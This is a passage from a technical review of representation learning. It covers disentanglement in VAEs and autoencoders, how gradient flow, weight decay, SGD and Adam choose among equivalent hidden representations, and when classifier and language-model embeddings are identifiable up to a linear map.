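Michlo and colleagues start from the errors that latent noise causes. When the encoder's distributions for two images overlap, the decoder sometimes reconstructs the wrong one. This adds little to the loss if the images are similar, so training places similar images close together in the latent space. Images are similar in this sense when the reconstruction loss between them, which the paper calls the perceived distance, is small. This loss is usually the average squared difference between pixels. In most standard datasets, perceived distance grows as a factor moves further from its starting value. Cars3D is an exception,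 and Michlo and colleagues suggest this may explain why VAEs tend to do worse on it.

Their own dataset, XYSquares, removes this relationship. Each image contains a red, a green and a blue square on a black background. The squares are 8 pixels wide, and each can occupy any cell of an 8 × 8 grid. The six factors are the horizontal and vertical positions of the three squares, so there are 8⁶ = 262,144 images.

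Moving the red square to any other position, whether next to it or across the image, switches off 64 red pixels and switches on 64 others. All 64 positions are therefore equally far apart in pixel distance. Rows and columns are obvious to a person, but pixel distances provide no basis for preferring them to any other way of labelling the positions.

Michlo and colleagues trained a β-VAE and a weakly supervised method, Ada-GVAE, which learns from pairs of images that share some factors. Even after an extensive search over settings, both methods' best scores were far below those on the standard datasets. The researchers then moved the grid positions closer together, so that neighbouring squares overlapped. With a spacing of one pixel, moving one step changes 16 pixels and moving seven steps changes 112. Disentanglement improved as the spacing decreased.

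They also restored disentanglement without changing the data, by adding a second term to the reconstruction loss that compares blurred versions of the original and the reconstruction. Blurring spreads each square over a wide area, so two nearby squares now overlap more than two distant ones. With this loss, both methods scored much higher on the original XYSquares.

Michlo and colleagues conclude that disentanglement is "largely accidental" and that researchers have paid too much attention to regularization. Their experiments support the claim that the reconstruction loss matters. But distances alone can't explain how a VAE chooses its axes because, as they note, rotating the latent space leaves all the distances between latent means unchanged. With a diagonal posterior, the reconstruction loss and the data determine which rotation is best. The blur worked because Michlo and colleagues knew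 that the factors were positions, and a different kind of factor would have needed a different loss.

### Recovering factors when distances are preserved

If the relationship between factors and distances is strong enough, it can guarantee disentanglement. *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) assumes that the data-generating process is a local isometry, meaning that a small step in the factors moves the observation by the same distance, whatever the starting point and direction. The Jacobian J then satisfies JᵀJ = I everywhere, so its columns are orthogonal and have length 1.

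This assumption removes most of the alternatives in Theorem 1. If two decoders produce the same images and both preserve small distances, the function that converts one decoder's latents into the other's must preserve small distances too. On a connected region, only rotations, reflections and shifts do this. The theorem's f generally changes small distances. In the earlier example with two uniform factors, it turned a step of 0.1 into one of about 0.07. The remaining ambiguity is a rotation, which linear ICA can remove if the factors are non-Gaussian.

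Horan and colleagues prove that running two older algorithms in sequence, Hessian eigenmaps and then ICA, recovers the factors as the number of images grows without limit. Hessian eigenmaps runs PCA on each image's nearest neighbours and combines the results into one set of coordinates, which match the true factors up to a linear map. ICA then undoes the linear map. The theorem also holds if the factors meet the isometry condition only after each is rescaled separately, but the method then recovers the rescaled factors.

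Tests on realistic images used StyleGAN2, an image generator, and varied two of its internal directions at a time. On 3,000 images of cats with different poses and fur colours, the combined method reached an average correlation of 0.97 with the true factors, compared with 0.39 for one of the autoencoders. The combined method succeeded on all eight sets of realistic images, while the standard autoencoders, some of them followed by ICA, did no better than PCA.

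Nelson and colleagues relax the assumption and apply it to ordinary autoencoders. The generating process may stretch or shrink small distances within fixed limits, and the decoder must obey similar limits. If the autoencoder also reconstructs the data perfectly and the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, ICA on its latent space recovers the factors approximately. The error depends on how much the process and the decoder distort distances.

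A moving square meets the condition. When a white square of side a shifts right by a small amount e, an area of a × e turns white on one side and an equal area turns black on the other, wherever the square is. A change in size has more effect on a large square than on a small one, but limits on the square's size and position bound the distortion. The squares in XYSquares move in jumps of eight pixels, so the dataset doesn't contain the small steps that the theory relies on.

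To test consistency, Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders with different seeds on handwritten digits. The less the decoder could distort distances, the more closely the two latent spaces agreed after one was rotated to best match the other. To test correctness, they trained autoencoders on four image datasets with known factors, varying only the weight decay, and then applied ICA. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights that also limits how much the decoder stretches distances. The table gives their results for modularity, the degree to which each coordinate carries only one factor.

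| Dataset | Plain autoencoder | Autoencoder and ICA | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Falcor3D (living room) | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D (kitchen) | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| MPI3D (real robot) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The large gain over the plain autoencoder on three datasets supports the theory. The advantage over the β-VAE comes almost entirely from Shapes3D. Without it, the averages would be 0.60 and 0.59. On compactness, which measures whether each factor occupies only one coordinate, the β-VAE averaged 0.55 against 0.40.

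Nelson and colleagues also used labels to choose their models, following an established protocol, and took the β-VAE's scores from an earlier paper by Hsu and colleagues. The comparison is therefore between best cases. It shows that good solutions exist among the trained autoencoders, but someone without labels might not find them. This may partly explain why the autoencoders in Horan and colleagues' experiments did so much worse, even with ICA.

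*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) goes further, arguing that orthogonal columns in the decoder's Jacobian are enough to make independent factors identifiable. It presents this as a direct challenge to the impossibility theorems. But those theorems allow any decoder, so a proof for a restricted class doesn't contradict them. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the analysis Allen cites, in which decoders whose Jacobians have orthogonal columns are not identifiable as a class.

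### Do natural data have the same structure?

Natural images, unlike the altered datasets, aren't designed to mislead a VAE. If natural factors usually have distinct effects on an image, and those effects grow steadily with the size of the change in the factor, a VAE's choice may be right more often than the altered datasets suggest. Zietlow and colleagues say it is unknown whether real data reliably have the convenient local structure of the benchmarks.

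The reply has some support. Random noise did no harm on Shapes3D, so the convenient structure can survive ordinary disturbances. Horan and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that images of faces with different expressions satisfy local isometry. But Michlo and colleagues did not need to optimize XYSquares against a network. They took the idea from a chess piece, which also moves between separate squares with no positions in between. The benchmarks are weak evidence about natural data, because most are synthetic and all of those in Locatello and colleagues' study have independent, uniformly distributed factors. Even MPI3D, which consists of real photographs, shows a robot that researchers moved through a planned set of positions.

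Checking a natural dataset for local isometry wouldn't settle the matter either. Horan and colleagues point out that any smooth surface of possible images has coordinates that come arbitrarily close to preserving local distances. Their theorem requires these coordinates to correspond to the factors someone wants to recover, and we can't confirm this from unlabelled images.

The closest thing to a practical test so far uses microscope images of cells. Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to the representations of a large pretrained autoencoder, hoping to separate biological differences from differences between laboratory plates. They then trained classifiers to detect whether researchers had disabled a particular gene, and tested them on plates the classifiers had not seen. For the gene MTOR, the chance that a classifier ranked an altered sample above an unaltered one was 66.3% with the original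 representation, 69.0% after PCA and 70.5% after PCA and ICA. Replacing ICA with a random rotation gave 67.9%. ICA also gave the best result for each of the other five genes. ICA's axes were therefore more useful than random ones, at least to a classifier that splits the data on one coordinate at a time. Nobody knows whether any of these axes follows a single biological factor, because the true factors aren't available for comparison.

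## What does the optimizer choose when the loss leaves the choice open?

A VAE's training loss is lower for some choices of axes than for others, but many networks train on losses that are the same for every choice. The simplest example is a linear autoencoder, which has no latent noise and no prior. An encoder matrix E turns an input x into hidden features Ex, and a decoder matrix W turns the features into a reconstruction WEx. Training minimizes the average squared difference between x and WEx. For any invertible matrix V, replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹ leaves every reconstruction unchanged. V can rotate the hidden features, as in the lamp example, but it can also stretch some relative to others. All these solutions have the same loss, so the one a run reaches depends on the optimizer and the starting weights.

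### What gradient flow conserves

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With one input of variance v and one hidden unit, the encoder and decoder are single numbers e and w, and the loss is v(1 − we)². Every pair with we = 1 reconstructs the input perfectly. Gradient flow changes the two weights at the rates

de/dt = 2vw(1 − we) and dw/dt = 2ve(1 − we).

Multiplying the first rate by e and the second by w gives the same result, so e² and w² change at the same rate and e² − w² stays constant. A run that starts at e = w = 0.5 has e² − w² = 0 and ends at e = w = 1. A run that starts at e = 1.25 and w = 0.25 has e² − w² = 1.5, so it ends at e ≈ 1.41 and w ≈ 0.71.

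For matrices, the conserved quantity is

C = EEᵀ − WᵀW.

Let Σ be the second-moment matrix of the training inputs and let Γ = (I − WE)Σ. Gradient flow gives dE/dt = 2WᵀΓ and dW/dt = 2ΓEᵀ. Both EEᵀ and WᵀW change at the rate 2(WᵀΓEᵀ + EΓᵀW), so EEᵀ − WᵀW keeps its initial value.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, use this law to calculate the hidden geometry at the end of training. At a global minimum, E = VUᵀ and W = UV⁻¹, where the columns of U are the leading principal directions of the data. It follows that EEᵀ = VVᵀ and WᵀW = (VVᵀ)⁻¹. Each eigenvalue λ of C therefore has a matching eigenvalue s of VVᵀ with s − 1/s = λ, which gives

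s = (λ + √(λ² + 4))/2.

Each squared feature scale s is the square of a factor by which the encoder stretches the data. Conserved eigenvalues of 0 and 1.5 give s = 1 and s = 2. The training data don't appear in this formula.

Shi and colleagues compare two runs using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score between 0 and 1. For each network, CKA subtracts the average features, then takes the inner product between the features of every pair of test inputs. The score is the cosine between the two networks' sets of inner products. Rotating a network's features, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change the score.

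Suppose one run ends with squared scales of 1 and 2 and another with 1 and 1. If the test inputs are white (uncorrelated and with equal variances), their CKA is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1) / (√(1² + 2²) × √(1² + 1²)) = 3/√10 ≈ 0.95.

Even with a CKA of 0.95, the two runs can differ in which inputs count as similar. Suppose one input lies 1 unit from a reference input, in the direction that only the first run stretches, and another lies 1.2 units away in the other direction. In the second run, the input at distance 1 is nearer. In the first, its distance grows to 1.41, so the other input is nearer. If two runs instead both have squared scales of 1 and 2 but stretch perpendicular directions, their CKA falls to 0.8.

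More training data doesn't remove the difference between runs. Shi and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that if two runs of gradient flow reach global minima from independent random starts, and the distribution of the initial C has a density, then the CKA of the two runs is below 1 with probability one. They also bound the probability that it is close to 1, and the bound depends on the test inputs and the distribution of starting weights but not on the training data. All global minima on one dataset do retain the same directions of the data in the hidden layer. More data helps when there are two datasets, because their minima come to retain the same directions as the datasets grow.

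### How weight decay and tied weights remove the stretching

Weight decay adds α(‖E‖² + ‖W‖²) to the loss, where ‖E‖² is the sum of the squared entries of E. The calculation above then gives dC/dt = −4αC, so the initial imbalance shrinks exponentially towards zero. At the global minimum, the squared scale along a principal direction with variance v is 1 − α/v if α < v. With variances of 4 and 1 and α = 0.1, every run ends with squared scales of 0.975 and 0.9.

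Tying the weights, so that W = Eᵀ throughout training, makes every squared scale exactly 1. Starting with small weights has nearly the same effect under gradient flow, because each squared scale differs from 1 by at most the largest absolute eigenvalue of the initial C.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on linear autoencoders, with training sets from 256 examples upwards and in the limit of infinite data. They counted two runs as agreeing if their CKA was at least 0.99, and called agreement reliable if they could be 95% confident that more than 90% of pairs agreed. With unregularized gradient descent, none of 48 pairs agreed at any finite size, and none of 500 pairs agreed in the limit. With weight decay, tied weights or small initial weights, agreement was reliable from 4,096 examples upwards.

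All of this leaves the rotation open. With tied weights, for instance, E = RUᵀ is a global minimum for every rotation R.

### The penalty implicit in stochastic gradient descent

In practice, training takes steps of finite size and usually computes each one from a few examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Earlier research found that SGD with step size η approximately minimizes

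E[ℓ] + η E‖∇ℓ‖²,

where ℓ is the loss on a single example, ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the weights, and E[·] is the average over examples. SGD therefore behaves as if the loss contained a penalty on large gradients.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show that this penalty can remove the stretching too. (The Platonic representation hypothesis is the claim that increasingly capable networks converge on a common representation.) They study an embedded deep linear network,

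f(x) = M_O W_D … W₁ M_I x.

Training changes the matrices W₁, …, W_D, while the invertible matrices M_I and M_O stay frozen and represent the rest of a larger network. The targets are y = V*x + ε, where the noise ε is independent of x and varies in every direction. Two such networks may differ in depth, width and frozen matrices. They may also receive the inputs transformed by different invertible matrices, such as Z_A x and Z_B x.

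The theorem assumes that both networks are wide enough to represent V* and have reached global minima of the penalized loss, in the limit of small η. It concludes that for any hidden layer h_A of one network and any hidden layer h_B of the other, there is a constant c with

c h_A(x₁)ᵀh_A(x₂) = h_B(x₁)ᵀh_B(x₂) for all inputs x₁ and x₂.

The two layers are therefore the same up to rotation and overall scale, so their CKA is exactly 1. Almost all global minima of the unpenalized loss lack this property. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers leaves the output unchanged, but generally changes the inner products in the hidden layer between them.

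The proof examines what such an insertion does to the gradients. Multiply one hidden unit's incoming weights by k and divide its outgoing weights by k. The gradient of the incoming weights is then divided by k, and the gradient of the outgoing weights is multiplied by k. If their average squared sizes were A and B, the penalty on them becomes

A/k² + Bk².

This has a single minimum, where the two terms are equal. Applying the same argument to transformations that mix two units gives a condition on the whole layer. At a global minimum, the network's only error is the noise ε, which is independent of x, so the condition reduces to the second-moment matrix of the hidden features being proportional to that of the gradients reaching them. The layers must also multiply to the correct overall map. Together, these requirements determine the hidden features up to rotation and scale, and the result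 does not depend on the frozen matrices or the form of the input.

For example, suppose a two-layer network learns to copy two uncorrelated inputs with variances 4 and 1, from targets with independent noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. If the encoder's squared scales are s₁ and s₂, the penalty is proportional to

5(1/s₁ + 1/s₂) + 2(4s₁ + s₂),

where 5 is the total variance of the inputs and 2 is the total variance of the noise. The minimum is at s₁ ≈ 0.79 and s₂ ≈ 1.58. The gradient penalty thus gives the less variable input twice the squared scale of the other, whatever the starting weights.

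Replacing the gradient penalty with a very small amount of weight decay would make both squared scales 1. The CKA between the two solutions on white test inputs is again 0.95. Networks trained with the same procedure match each other, but they don't match networks trained with the other procedure. Ziyin and Chuang likewise note that weight decay balances the sizes of the weights while the gradient penalty balances the sizes of the gradients, and that the two often conflict.

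### Why the two theorems are compatible

According to Shi and colleagues, the starting weights permanently affect the hidden geometry, whereas under Ziyin and Chuang's theorem this effect disappears completely. The results differ because the two analyses take their limits in a different order. Shi and colleagues use gradient flow, which sets the step size to zero from the start and so has no gradient penalty. Ziyin and Chuang let training finish at a finite step size and only then let the step size shrink.

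The loss moves the weights to a perfect fit, and the gradient penalty then moves them slowly through the set of perfect fits. Because the penalty is proportional to the step size η, smaller steps need much longer training to move the weights the same distance. Gradient flow stops at the first perfect fit it reaches. Ziyin and Chuang derive the same conservation law and list gradient flow among the ways agreement can fail.

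Their list also includes weight decay, which brings runs into agreement in Shi and colleagues' theorem. The runs agree there because Shi and colleagues give both networks the inputs in the same form. Suppose instead that one copying network receives x and the other receives x with its first coordinate doubled. With slight weight decay, the first network's squared scales are 1 and 1, while the second's, measured relative to the original x, are 2 and 1. The CKA between the two networks on white inputs is again 0.95. The gradient penalty would change only the overall scale.

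Agreement can also fail for other reasons:

- The targets of the two networks differ by a linear transformation, or each network's data contain features that the other's lack.
- One network stops at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum.
- The loss curves so steeply around the agreeing solution that SGD cannot settle there with its step size.

The proof also fails when the network's errors depend on x. This excludes an autoencoder with fewer hidden units than inputs, because its error is the part of x that it discards. The theorem describes the minima of an approximate objective and doesn't prove that SGD reaches them. But Ziyin and Chuang report that earlier experiments with deep linear networks found the predicted alignment.

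The label noise is also essential. If a network can fit every target exactly, the gradient on every example is zero at every exact fit, so the penalty is zero at all of these fits and cannot favour one over another.

### Different representations with the same function

Networks that compute the same function can differ greatly inside if nothing narrows the choice among them. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives formulas for all the solutions of two-layer linear networks. The hidden features can be arranged in almost any way, and in one example they trace the outline of an elephant.

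Braun and colleagues then did something similar with a nonlinear network whose hidden units were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. After training the network on handwritten digits, they altered its hidden activations for 1,024 images until the activations together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

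Braun and colleagues also asked which practical advantages would narrow the choice. In the linear case, accuracy on new data doesn't, because it depends only on the product WE. Robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't either, for the same reason. Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss increases with

‖EX‖² + ‖W‖²,

where X contains the training inputs. The solutions that minimize this sum all have the same inner products between hidden features, so they agree up to rotation.

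In the copying example, minimizing this sum, like the gradient penalty, gives the less variable input twice the squared scale of the other. The solutions most robust to weight noise generally differ from those with the smallest weights, but Braun and colleagues prove that the two coincide when the inputs are white.

The pattern partly carried over to ReLU networks. Braun and colleagues trained networks from eight random starts, then changed their hidden layers without changing their outputs, for instance by duplicating units or rescaling weights. When noise was added to the weights, these altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals, though duplication did less harm because the noise partly averaged out. An alteration that affected only input directions absent from the training data did not change robustness to weight noise. Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure for this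 robustness may explain why separate networks develop similar representations, but they call it an inductive bias rather than a general principle.

### When the path of training makes the choice

Even when no penalty distinguishes the exact fits, SGD can favour some of them because of the path it takes. In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) prove this for a two-layer ReLU network trained without explicit regularization. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is the noiseless linear function βθᵀx, where θ is a unit vector.

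Two ReLUs can represent a linear function because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. With two hidden neurons, an exact fit requires one to point along θ and the other along −θ. With four, the network can use two opposite pairs, one tilted to each side of θ, so that the sideways parts cancel. Any tilt below 90 degrees works, so there are infinitely many exact fits. SGD would never leave any of them, because all the gradients there are zero.

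Tsikouras and colleagues prove that if the starting weights are small enough, SGD still brings every neuron close to θ or −θ with high probability. Early in training, the network's output is almost zero, so its error almost equals the target. Averaged over Gaussian inputs, this error pushes each neuron's incoming weights towards θ or −θ, depending on the sign of that neuron's output weight. The strength of the push doesn't depend on the neuron's current direction.

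As the incoming weights grow in that direction, the output weight grows faster, which makes the incoming weights grow faster too. Both grow exponentially, while the part of the incoming weights perpendicular to that direction stays near its initial size. By the time the network begins to fit the target, the perpendicular part is negligible.

The starting weights determine how much each neuron contributes. For each neuron, let a be the size of its initial output weight and b the component of its initial incoming weights along its eventual direction, θ. Its share of the final contribution from neurons with the same sign is proportional to (a + b)². Suppose two such neurons start with output and incoming weights of size 1. If one starts along θ and the other starts 60 degrees away, their values of a + b are 2 and 1.5, so their shares are 64% and 36%. In simulations with 4, 16 and 64 neurons,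 the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and actual shares was at least 0.948 at each width.

These shares hardly affect agreement between whole layers. Neurons that point in the same direction respond in proportion to one another, so their contributions to the inner product between two inputs add up. Tsikouras and colleagues' solution fixes the total for each sign, however it is divided among the neurons. Two runs therefore end with nearly the same hidden layer up to rotation, even though a given neuron may be strong in one run and weak in the other. The proof requires very small starting weights and a linear target, and the researchers leave open the cases of larger starting weights and richer targets.

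### Tests on image classifiers

Shi and colleagues also looked for the conserved imbalance in larger networks, which they trained on CIFAR-5m, a large set of small labelled images. Each network ended in a linear part that compressed its features into nine coordinates and computed the outputs from those. As in the autoencoder, the final layer could undo any invertible change to these coordinates.

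The researchers measured how much more two runs differed in these coordinates than in their outputs, in units of the standard deviation of the output difference across pairs of runs. When they trained the linear part by gradient flow, the imbalance between its two layers added 0.54 units with 25,000 training images and 0.59 with 250,000. The effect therefore also occurs outside the linear autoencoder, and ten times as much data did not remove it.

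Momentum is a common variant of gradient descent in which each step carries over part of the previous one. With momentum, the imbalance added about five times as much. Momentum breaks the conservation law, but the runs still didn't agree. Even when the two layers started balanced, or with small weights, momentum created more imbalance than gradient flow in all eight comparisons. This suggests that finite steps alone don't guarantee agreement, though it doesn't refute Ziyin and Chuang, whose theorem concerns plain SGD in a linear model.

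Weight decay worked as predicted. With 250,000 images, the relative distances between test images in the nine coordinates agreed in all 96 pairs of runs, and the coordinates differed no more between runs than the outputs did.

However, several predictions that Shi and colleagues recorded in advance failed. They expected runs without weight decay to disagree often about which test images were nearest neighbours, but with 250,000 images, all 96 pairs agreed. They also expected small starting weights to make runs with momentum agree about as often as runs with weight decay, but the runs with momentum agreed less often.

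They also expected networks trained by gradient flow from balanced or small weights to agree reliably on relative distances. This happened in only one of four combinations of starting weights and dataset size. A difference of about 3 units remained that was unrelated to the imbalance. The conserved imbalance therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement in these networks, and the linear theory doesn't explain the rest.

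### Adam and the coordinate axes

Weight decay and SGD's gradient penalty can remove the stretching, but both treat all rotations of the hidden layer alike. Adam does not, because it uses a separate step size for each weight. The effect shows up in transformers, whose layers all read from and add to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. According to the usual mathematical description, rotating this list and adjusting the weights to match would not change the output, so its individual coordinates should have no special role.

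In practice they do. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* and provisionally concluded that Adam is responsible. They confidently ruled out two other possible causes, layer normalization (a step that rescales the residual stream) and rounding errors in computer arithmetic.

*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* describes a later experiment that tested the explanation by changing the optimizer used to train a language model with 12 million parameters on simple stories. Training with Adam reproduced the unusual coordinates, but training with SGD did not. This is direct evidence for the role of Adam, though it comes from a very small model.

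Caples, who worked on the experiment, explains that SGD treats all directions the same. It doesn't push features out of alignment with the coordinates, but a random start is very unlikely to align them. He therefore guesses that if someone trained with Adam first and then switched to SGD, the special coordinates would persist.

Like the random query biases, these coordinates are unrelated to the factors behind the data. A feature that lines up with a coordinate in one network may not line up with any coordinate in another network.

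### The remaining rotation

The table shows what each procedure does to the two ambiguities, assuming that training reaches a global minimum in the settings described above.

| Procedure | Stretching of the hidden features | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | Depends on the starting weights | Remains |
| Gradient flow from small weights | Nearly removed | Remains |
| Weight decay | Removed if the networks receive inputs in the same form | Remains |
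| Tied weights | Removed | Remains |
| SGD's gradient penalty, with label noise | Removed, apart from overall scale | Remains |
| Adam | No comparable theorem | Favours coordinate axes, but not necessarily those of the factors |

Even when runs agree perfectly up to rotation, their features may not correspond to individual factors. If a linear autoencoder with tied weights and two hidden units is trained on the lamp's two sensors, its hidden features are always the two readings rotated by some angle. Any two runs have a CKA of 1, but the angle can differ between them, and there may be no coordinate for brightness in either run.

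Running PCA on the hidden features would make the runs agree, but it would still find the correct angle only in the room with one lamp. Finding the correct angle in both rooms requires an assumption about the factors, such as the non-Gaussianity that linear ICA relies on, and none of these optimizers supplies one.

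## Does the problem arise for networks trained to predict?

The impossibility theorems concern models that generate the observations x from latent variables through an unrestricted decoder. Many widely used networks instead predict an output y from an input x. An image classifier predicts a picture's label, and a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding text. These networks are trained on pairs of x and y, and they only have to model the conditional distribution p(y|x), not the distribution of x.

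These networks also end in a simple step. From an input x, the network computes M numbers, the embedding f(x). It also has M numbers for every possible label y, the unembedding g(y). The inner products f(x)·g(y) are the network's logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

In the proof of the 2019 theorem, the entangled model fits the data because its decoder can undo any nonlinear scrambling of the factors. In these prediction networks, only an inner product follows the embedding f(x), so new unembeddings can compensate for a linear change to f(x) but not for a nonlinear one. Linear ICA benefits from a similar restriction, because it allows only linear mixing.

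### Linear identifiability

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a theorem from this restriction. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, give it in the following form. Take two networks, (f, g) and (f′, g′), with the same M and the same labels. Choose a reference label y₀ and let g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀). The theorem has two assumptions:

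- The two networks give every label the same probability for every input.
- The first network meets a diversity condition. There are M labels whose vectors g₀(y) are linearly independent, and M inputs whose embeddings are linearly independent after subtracting the embedding of a reference input.

Then there is an invertible matrix A such that, for all x and y,

f(x) = A f′(x) and g₀(y) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹ g₀′(y).

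The proof compares log-probabilities. The denominator of the softmax is the same for every label, so it cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another:

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·g₀(y).

The left-hand side is the same for both networks, so f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y). If L and L′ are the matrices whose columns are g₀(y) and g₀′(y) for the M labels in the diversity condition, then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). Because L is invertible, f(x) = A f′(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. A must also be invertible, because otherwise the first network's embeddings could not span all M dimensions.

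For example, suppose a network with two coordinates has the unembeddings (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (0, 0) for "car". If it gives a picture the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the picture's embedding must be (ln 8, ln 1), or about (2.08, 0). If a second network has the unembeddings (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0), the same probabilities require an embedding of about (1.04, 1.04). For every picture, the first network's coordinates are the sum and difference of the second network's coordinates.

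Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(y|x) over the data. With unlimited data, this loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. If the network can represent the true probabilities, all minimizers make the same predictions, and under the diversity condition they are consistent up to a linear map. Roeder and colleagues show that the theorem applies to many kinds of network, including the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. The layers below the last can have any architecture, which can differ between the two networks.

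This is a much smaller ambiguity than in the unrestricted generative case, but A can still rotate and stretch the embedding in any way, so the individual coordinates have no special status. The theorem also covers only the last layer before the softmax, and it compares two networks with each other, not with the factors behind the data. Suppose a network predicts a label from the two light sensors, and the label depends on the readings in the same way whether the room has one lamp or two. Then the best predictions are the same in both rooms, so the embedding contains no information about which room it is.

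### Dimensions that don't affect the predictions

The diversity condition requires at least M + 1 labels. Language models usually have enough. As Nielsen and colleagues note, GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, while its embeddings have at most a few thousand coordinates. But an image classifier with ten classes and 512 coordinates has too few labels. The differences between its ten unembeddings span at most nine dimensions. Moving an embedding along any of the other 503 doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so two classifiers with identical predictions can have embeddings that differ arbitrarily in those dimensions.

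*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) derives a general test from this kind of freedom. Many pairs of a representation and a final step can produce the same predictor, so a property of the representation follows from the predictor only if it is the same for every such pair we are willing to consider.

Many properties fail the test because we can append any quantity q(x) to the representation and give it no weight in the final step. A bird classifier could store the background of each photograph this way without changing its predictions, but a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on the representation) might then detect the background. We therefore can't infer from a classifier's accuracy that its representation leaves out irrelevant information. Sevetlidis also trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land or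 water backgrounds. Networks trained with different constraints on the representation had similar accuracy but measurably different representations.

Linear identifiability doesn't contradict this, because the diversity condition excludes the construction. If a coordinate has zero weight for every label, the unembeddings can't span all M dimensions. Some properties do pass the test among networks of the same size that meet the condition. For example, the predictions determine whether a linear probe can read beak colour from the embedding, because networks with the same predictions have embeddings that differ only by an invertible linear map, which doesn't affect what linear probes can read. The predictions don't determine whether coordinate 5 follows beak colour, because the map can mix coordinate 5 with the others.

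### When the predictions are only nearly equal

Two trained networks never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen and colleagues proved that even when two networks' predictions are close in KL divergence, their embeddings can be far from linearly related. KL divergence matters here because cross-entropy training, like maximizing the likelihood, minimizes a KL divergence from the true distribution.

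In this construction, the first network's unembeddings all have length ρ and point in different directions. Each input's embedding lies closest in angle to the unembedding of its most probable label, so the embeddings form one cluster per label. The second network uses the same directions but assigns them to different labels, and each cluster moves with its label. With enough labels, some of these reassignments give clusters new neighbours, so no linear map can reproduce them.

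As ρ grows, both networks become more certain of the same label for each input, so the KL divergence approaches zero, but the embeddings don't change. In a simulation, increasing ρ from 3 to 18 lowered the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the two sets of embeddings, which is 1 when they match up to an invertible linear map, never rose above 0.001.

This is because the KL divergence weights each label by its probability, while the proof of linear identifiability depends on the logarithms of all the probabilities, including tiny ones. Suppose two networks assign nearly all the probability to "truck" for a picture. The first gives "automobile" a probability of one in a million and "horse" one in a billion, and the second swaps these two values. The KL divergence for this picture is only about 0.000007. But the log-probability of each of these two labels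 differs by 6.9 between the networks, so the embeddings may have to differ a lot.

Many image datasets give each picture exactly one label. The ideal probability of that label is 1, which a softmax can approach but never reach. Nielsen and colleagues prove as a corollary that, on such a dataset, two networks can get an arbitrarily low cross-entropy loss while their embeddings are still far from linearly related.

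A similar pattern appeared in classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one trained network and between automobiles and horses in another. The networks had nearly equal test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the networks' predictions weren't close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The embeddings also had only two dimensions, which leaves little room to arrange ten clusters consistently. The experiment does show that similar test losses don't guarantee similar embeddings.

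### Distances that give a guarantee

To get a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance based on log-probabilities. For each label, they rescale the two networks' log-probabilities by how much these vary across inputs, then take the standard deviation of their difference. They do the same for each input across labels. The distance is essentially the largest of these values. If it is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the two representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε.

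The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, so the bound is uninformative for them. In experiments on simpler artificial data, though, distance was still related to similarity. Wider networks had smaller distances between runs, on average, and more similar representations.

A follow-up uses a simpler measure. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, define the logit distance d as the root-mean-square distance between two networks' logits, after shifting each network's logits to average zero for every input. They prove that

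mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ),

where μ is the M-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of one network's logits. If M = 10, μ = 0.5 and d² = 0.1, for instance, the correlation is at least 0.98. The guarantee weakens when the logits hardly vary in one of the M directions, because a small change in the logits can then hide a large change in the embedding.

The KL divergence also limits the logit distance, but only if every label has at least some minimum probability τ for every input. In that case,

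d² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) × KL.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 0.00002. Even then, the factor in front of the KL divergence is about 23 million, so the bound allows a squared logit distance of 23 when the divergence is only one millionth. Most tokens in real text are far less probable than this, so the factor is even larger. A better proof wouldn't tighten the bound much, because Nielsen and colleagues show that its dependence on τ is close to the best possible.

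### Copying a teacher's predictions
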